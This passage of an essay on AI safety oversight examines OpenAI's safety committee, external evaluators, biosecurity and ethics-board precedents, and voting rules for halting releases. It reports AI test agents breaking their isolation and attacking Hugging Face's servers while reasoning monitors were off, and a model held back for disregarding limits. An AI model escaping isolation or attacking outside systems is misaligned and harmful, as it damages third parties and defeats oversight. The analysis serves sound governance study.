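The committee gets its information later than the advisory group and has less time to examine it. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an earlier model, and would receive regular reports and meet safety staff. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said that on many other occasions its requests for more data had delayed a model in practice, and that nobody had resisted.

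This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But members can only ask for data about problems they suspect. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, found no sign that the committee had its own staff. Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote the coalition's report, had told reporters a year earlier that the committee's value would depend partly on whether it could hire staff (Fortune, 2025).

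An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much can happen below a board. Around 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another during tests, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own technical report:

- OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, but advised that they need not stop them.
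- The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.
- After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about the earlier warnings. If staff didn't, the committee could not have acted on the warnings, and a different voting rule or more expert members would have made no difference. If staff did, the committee may have misjudged the danger. The two possibilities would need different remedies.

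Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it almost impossible to tell how well they worked. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and lost her seat when he returned, which may colour her account. OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular, but a board that did not know about the release could not have judged whether it was safe.

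### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters at the time that a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult is more useful but also more likely to do things nobody authorised. The new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones and worse at respecting limits.

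The company had therefore weighed one quality against another, a trade-off that no single test score could have settled. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that the company planned to use the model as a basis for further training and to study the causes of its faults.

How OpenAI reached the decision is much less clear. Jain explained the reasons, but the news reports mention no recommendation from the advisory group, no action by the committee and no dissent. The group could have considered the faults as part of its review of safeguards against a model that disobeys, or safety staff and executives could have settled the matter before it reached either board. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the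 decision but said outsiders need a way to find out how the company makes such choices.

The outcome is some evidence that bad test results can reach people with the power to act on them, even shortly before a planned launch. It is weak evidence about how well the boards work, because they may have had little influence on it.

OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra that month, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattack. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of such models until it had specified suitable safeguards. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework still contained no standard for these safeguards, although OpenAI had announced new protections and promised to update the framework. Without a written standard, two capable reviewers could read the same report and disagree about whether the safeguards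 were good enough, much as the graders of business cases disagreed when each used their own scoring guide.

### Letting outsiders see for themselves

In autumn 2026 two AI companies gave outside evaluators a way to gather evidence directly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

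OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the four groups named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, each within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They can publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement also includes conflict-of-interest rules and a procedure for settling disputes.

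A second route for information can help a board a good deal. In the opening example, 27 per cent of dangerous flaws never reach the board. If outside evaluators found half of these and told the board directly, it would hear of 86 per cent instead of 73. The gain would be smaller if the evaluators relied on the company's own test logs, since they would tend to miss the same flaws. METR also works at both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect both.

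Limits on publication matter less for a board than for the public. Company directors who receive the full version can still read what was redacted or delayed, while a delay could leave outsiders with nothing to read until after a release. An agreed limit on what evaluators can examine is more serious, because the problem may lie outside it. In the Hugging Face incident, an evaluator allowed to study only the finished model could have missed what the agents were doing during tests.

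### The biosecurity board that reversed itself

US officials faced a similar problem with two studies of bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin changed the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists and other experts that advises the US government, considered whether the papers would help someone start a pandemic. In December 2011 it unanimously advised the researchers to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

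The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read revised manuscripts, heard from both researchers and received a classified briefing. Fouchier explained that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than many readers of the first version had believed. Members then voted 18 to 0 for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's.

Four months earlier, the board had voted unanimously for nearly the opposite. Both votes may have been reasonable, since the papers and the evidence had changed. But the reversal suggests that the members' agreement depended largely on what they had all just read and heard.

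One of them, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, wrote to the National Institutes of Health in April that officials had designed the agenda and list of speakers to produce the result they got. He complained that the board had heard from researchers with a stake in the outcome and had heard too little from experts without one. Officials disputed this.

Selection of this kind can mislead a board even if nobody says anything false. Suppose nine findings bear on whether to publish, and each points to the right answer seven times in ten. Both answers are equally likely beforehand. If a board sees three findings chosen at random and all three favour publication, the odds that publication is right are 12.7 to 1. But suppose the organisers look through all nine and present three that favour publication whenever there are at least three. They will find three in almost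 every case where publication is right and in 54 per cent of cases where it is wrong, so the same three findings then leave odds of only 1.9 to 1.

Members who suspect such selection should therefore ask what else the organisers looked at. Osterholm's complaint does not prove that this happened in March 2012, and 17 other members heard the same speakers and did not publicly make the same complaint. A fairer test would have been to let members who opposed publication choose some of the speakers.

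### One protocol, many ethics boards

Research ethics boards decide whether studies on people may go ahead. Several researchers have compared the ways many of these boards handled the same proposal, a comparison that is not available for safety boards.

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) tracked one observational study through the boards of 43 hospitals and clinics in the US veterans' health system. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one and one rejected it as too risky. Two boards picked at random would have handled it the same way 56 per cent of the time. If the rules had one right answer, at least 12 of the 43 boards got it wrong. Disagreement can therefore limit how many boards could be right, even when nobody knows the right answer.

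Nearly all the boards agreed on the more important question of whether the study could go ahead. They disagreed mostly about how much scrutiny it needed.

Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001) found differences that mattered more to patients among sixteen boards that reviewed the same trial of treatments for severe lung failure. One waived the requirement for consent, five allowed relatives to consent by telephone and three let the researchers enrol prisoners. Local law or the patients at a particular hospital may explain some of this variation, but local conditions seem unlikely to explain all of it.

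Both studies measured agreement. Goldman and Katz (1982) came closer to measuring accuracy by sending 22 university boards three deliberately flawed proposals. The boards applied scientific, ethical and consent standards inconsistently.

The United States now requires most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single ethics board. This saves a great deal of time, since Green and colleagues' team had spent about 4,680 staff hours getting approvals from separate boards. But it also hides disagreement without resolving it, because nobody learns what the other boards, 42 in Green's study, would have decided. An AI company with one safety board has the same problem. It could occasionally give the same reports to a second group, working separately, to find out how much a verdict depends on who sits on the board.

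### Majority or veto

A board also has to decide how many objections should stop a release. Suppose each of five reviewers flags a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one reviewer can veto a release, the board approves a dangerous model only when all five miss the danger, which happens 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵). But it also blocks 41 per cent of safe models, because the chance that no reviewer flags a safe model is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

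The table compares this rule with two others, and shows what happens if two of the five know nothing and flag half of all models at random:

| Flags needed to stop a release | Five informed: dangerous models stopped | Five informed: safe models stopped | Two guess: dangerous models stopped | Two guess: safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (a veto) | 99.97% | 41% | 99.8% | 82% |
| Two | 99.3% | 8% | 97% | 39% |
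| Three (a majority) | 94% | 0.9% | 82% | 8% |

With five informed reviewers, requiring two flags looks like a good compromise. It stops nearly as many dangerous models as a veto does, but only a fifth as many safe ones. The best rule depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Each flag multiplies the odds of danger by 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1), and each reviewer who does not flag multiplies them by 2/9 (0.2 ÷ 0.9). If exactly one of the five reviewers flags a model, the odds are 461 to 1 that it is safe. If exactly two do, the odds are about 13 to 1. The board should stop a release on a single flag only if a wrong release would be more than 461 times as harmful as a wrong delay. It should require two flags if the ratio is between 13 and 461, and a majority if the ratio is somewhat below 13.

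OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If releasing a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of causing $300 billion of damage, and holding back a safe model costs $1 billion, the ratio of expected damage to the cost of delay is 30, and the rule of two flags is best. If the damage were certain, the ratio would be 300 and the same rule would still be best. A veto becomes the best rule only if the potential harm is larger or delay costs less.

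Two uninformed reviewers do far more damage under a veto than under majority rule, raising the veto's false alarms from 41 to 82 per cent. If one model in ten is dangerous, a model that such a board has stopped has only a 12 per cent chance of being dangerous. The company would learn almost nothing from the board's objection, and executives would soon have good reason to overrule it. A single member who always flagged "to be on the safe side" would stop every release. If the two uninformed reviewers abstain, a veto stops 99.2 per cent of dangerous models and 27 per cent of safe ones, so a board that gives every member a veto has a particularly strong reason to let uninformed members abstain.

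A veto may also catch fewer dangers than the table suggests, because members may hesitate to use it, as jurors do under a unanimity rule. If the other four have approved the model, the odds are 461 to 1 that it is safe, so a reviewer may keep a well-founded worry to themselves. Discussion before the vote can reduce this problem here too.

No voting rule can make up for evidence the board never receives. Suppose that the board hears of only 73 per cent of dangerous flaws, and that reviewers treat the remaining dangerous models as they would safe ones. Five informed reviewers then stop 69 per cent of dangerous models by majority vote, and 84 per cent if any one of them can veto. The veto exceeds 73 per cent only because false alarms stop some of the dangerous models whose flaws were never reported. Even with a thousand reviewers, a majority vote would stop no more than 73 per cent.

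### What the public record leaves out

Choosing between these rules for a real board requires knowing how often its members flag dangerous models and how often they flag safe ones. Outsiders can estimate similar rates for FDA committees, because the agency publishes members' votes and reasons. AI companies publish few votes or dissents. OpenAI's framework provides for internal records of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The public gets the company's reasons for a release, which need not include the arguments against it.

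Even full records would not show how often a board was right, because nobody sees what an unreleased model would have done. Incidents during testing may be more informative, since they can happen whether or not a release follows. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines California's law on frontier AI, which relies on companies to disclose such evidence and on public bodies to check it. These disclosures could eventually show which warnings came before an incident, though not necessarily how a board interpreted them.

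It is not yet possible to tell whether OpenAI's boards are more accurate than the executives they advise or oversee. Kolter's two formal delays could mean the committee was vigilant, or that it accepted many models it should have questioned. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and why the committee used its powers. Even the names of the two delayed models would let outsiders compare the committee's doubts with how those models behaved after release.
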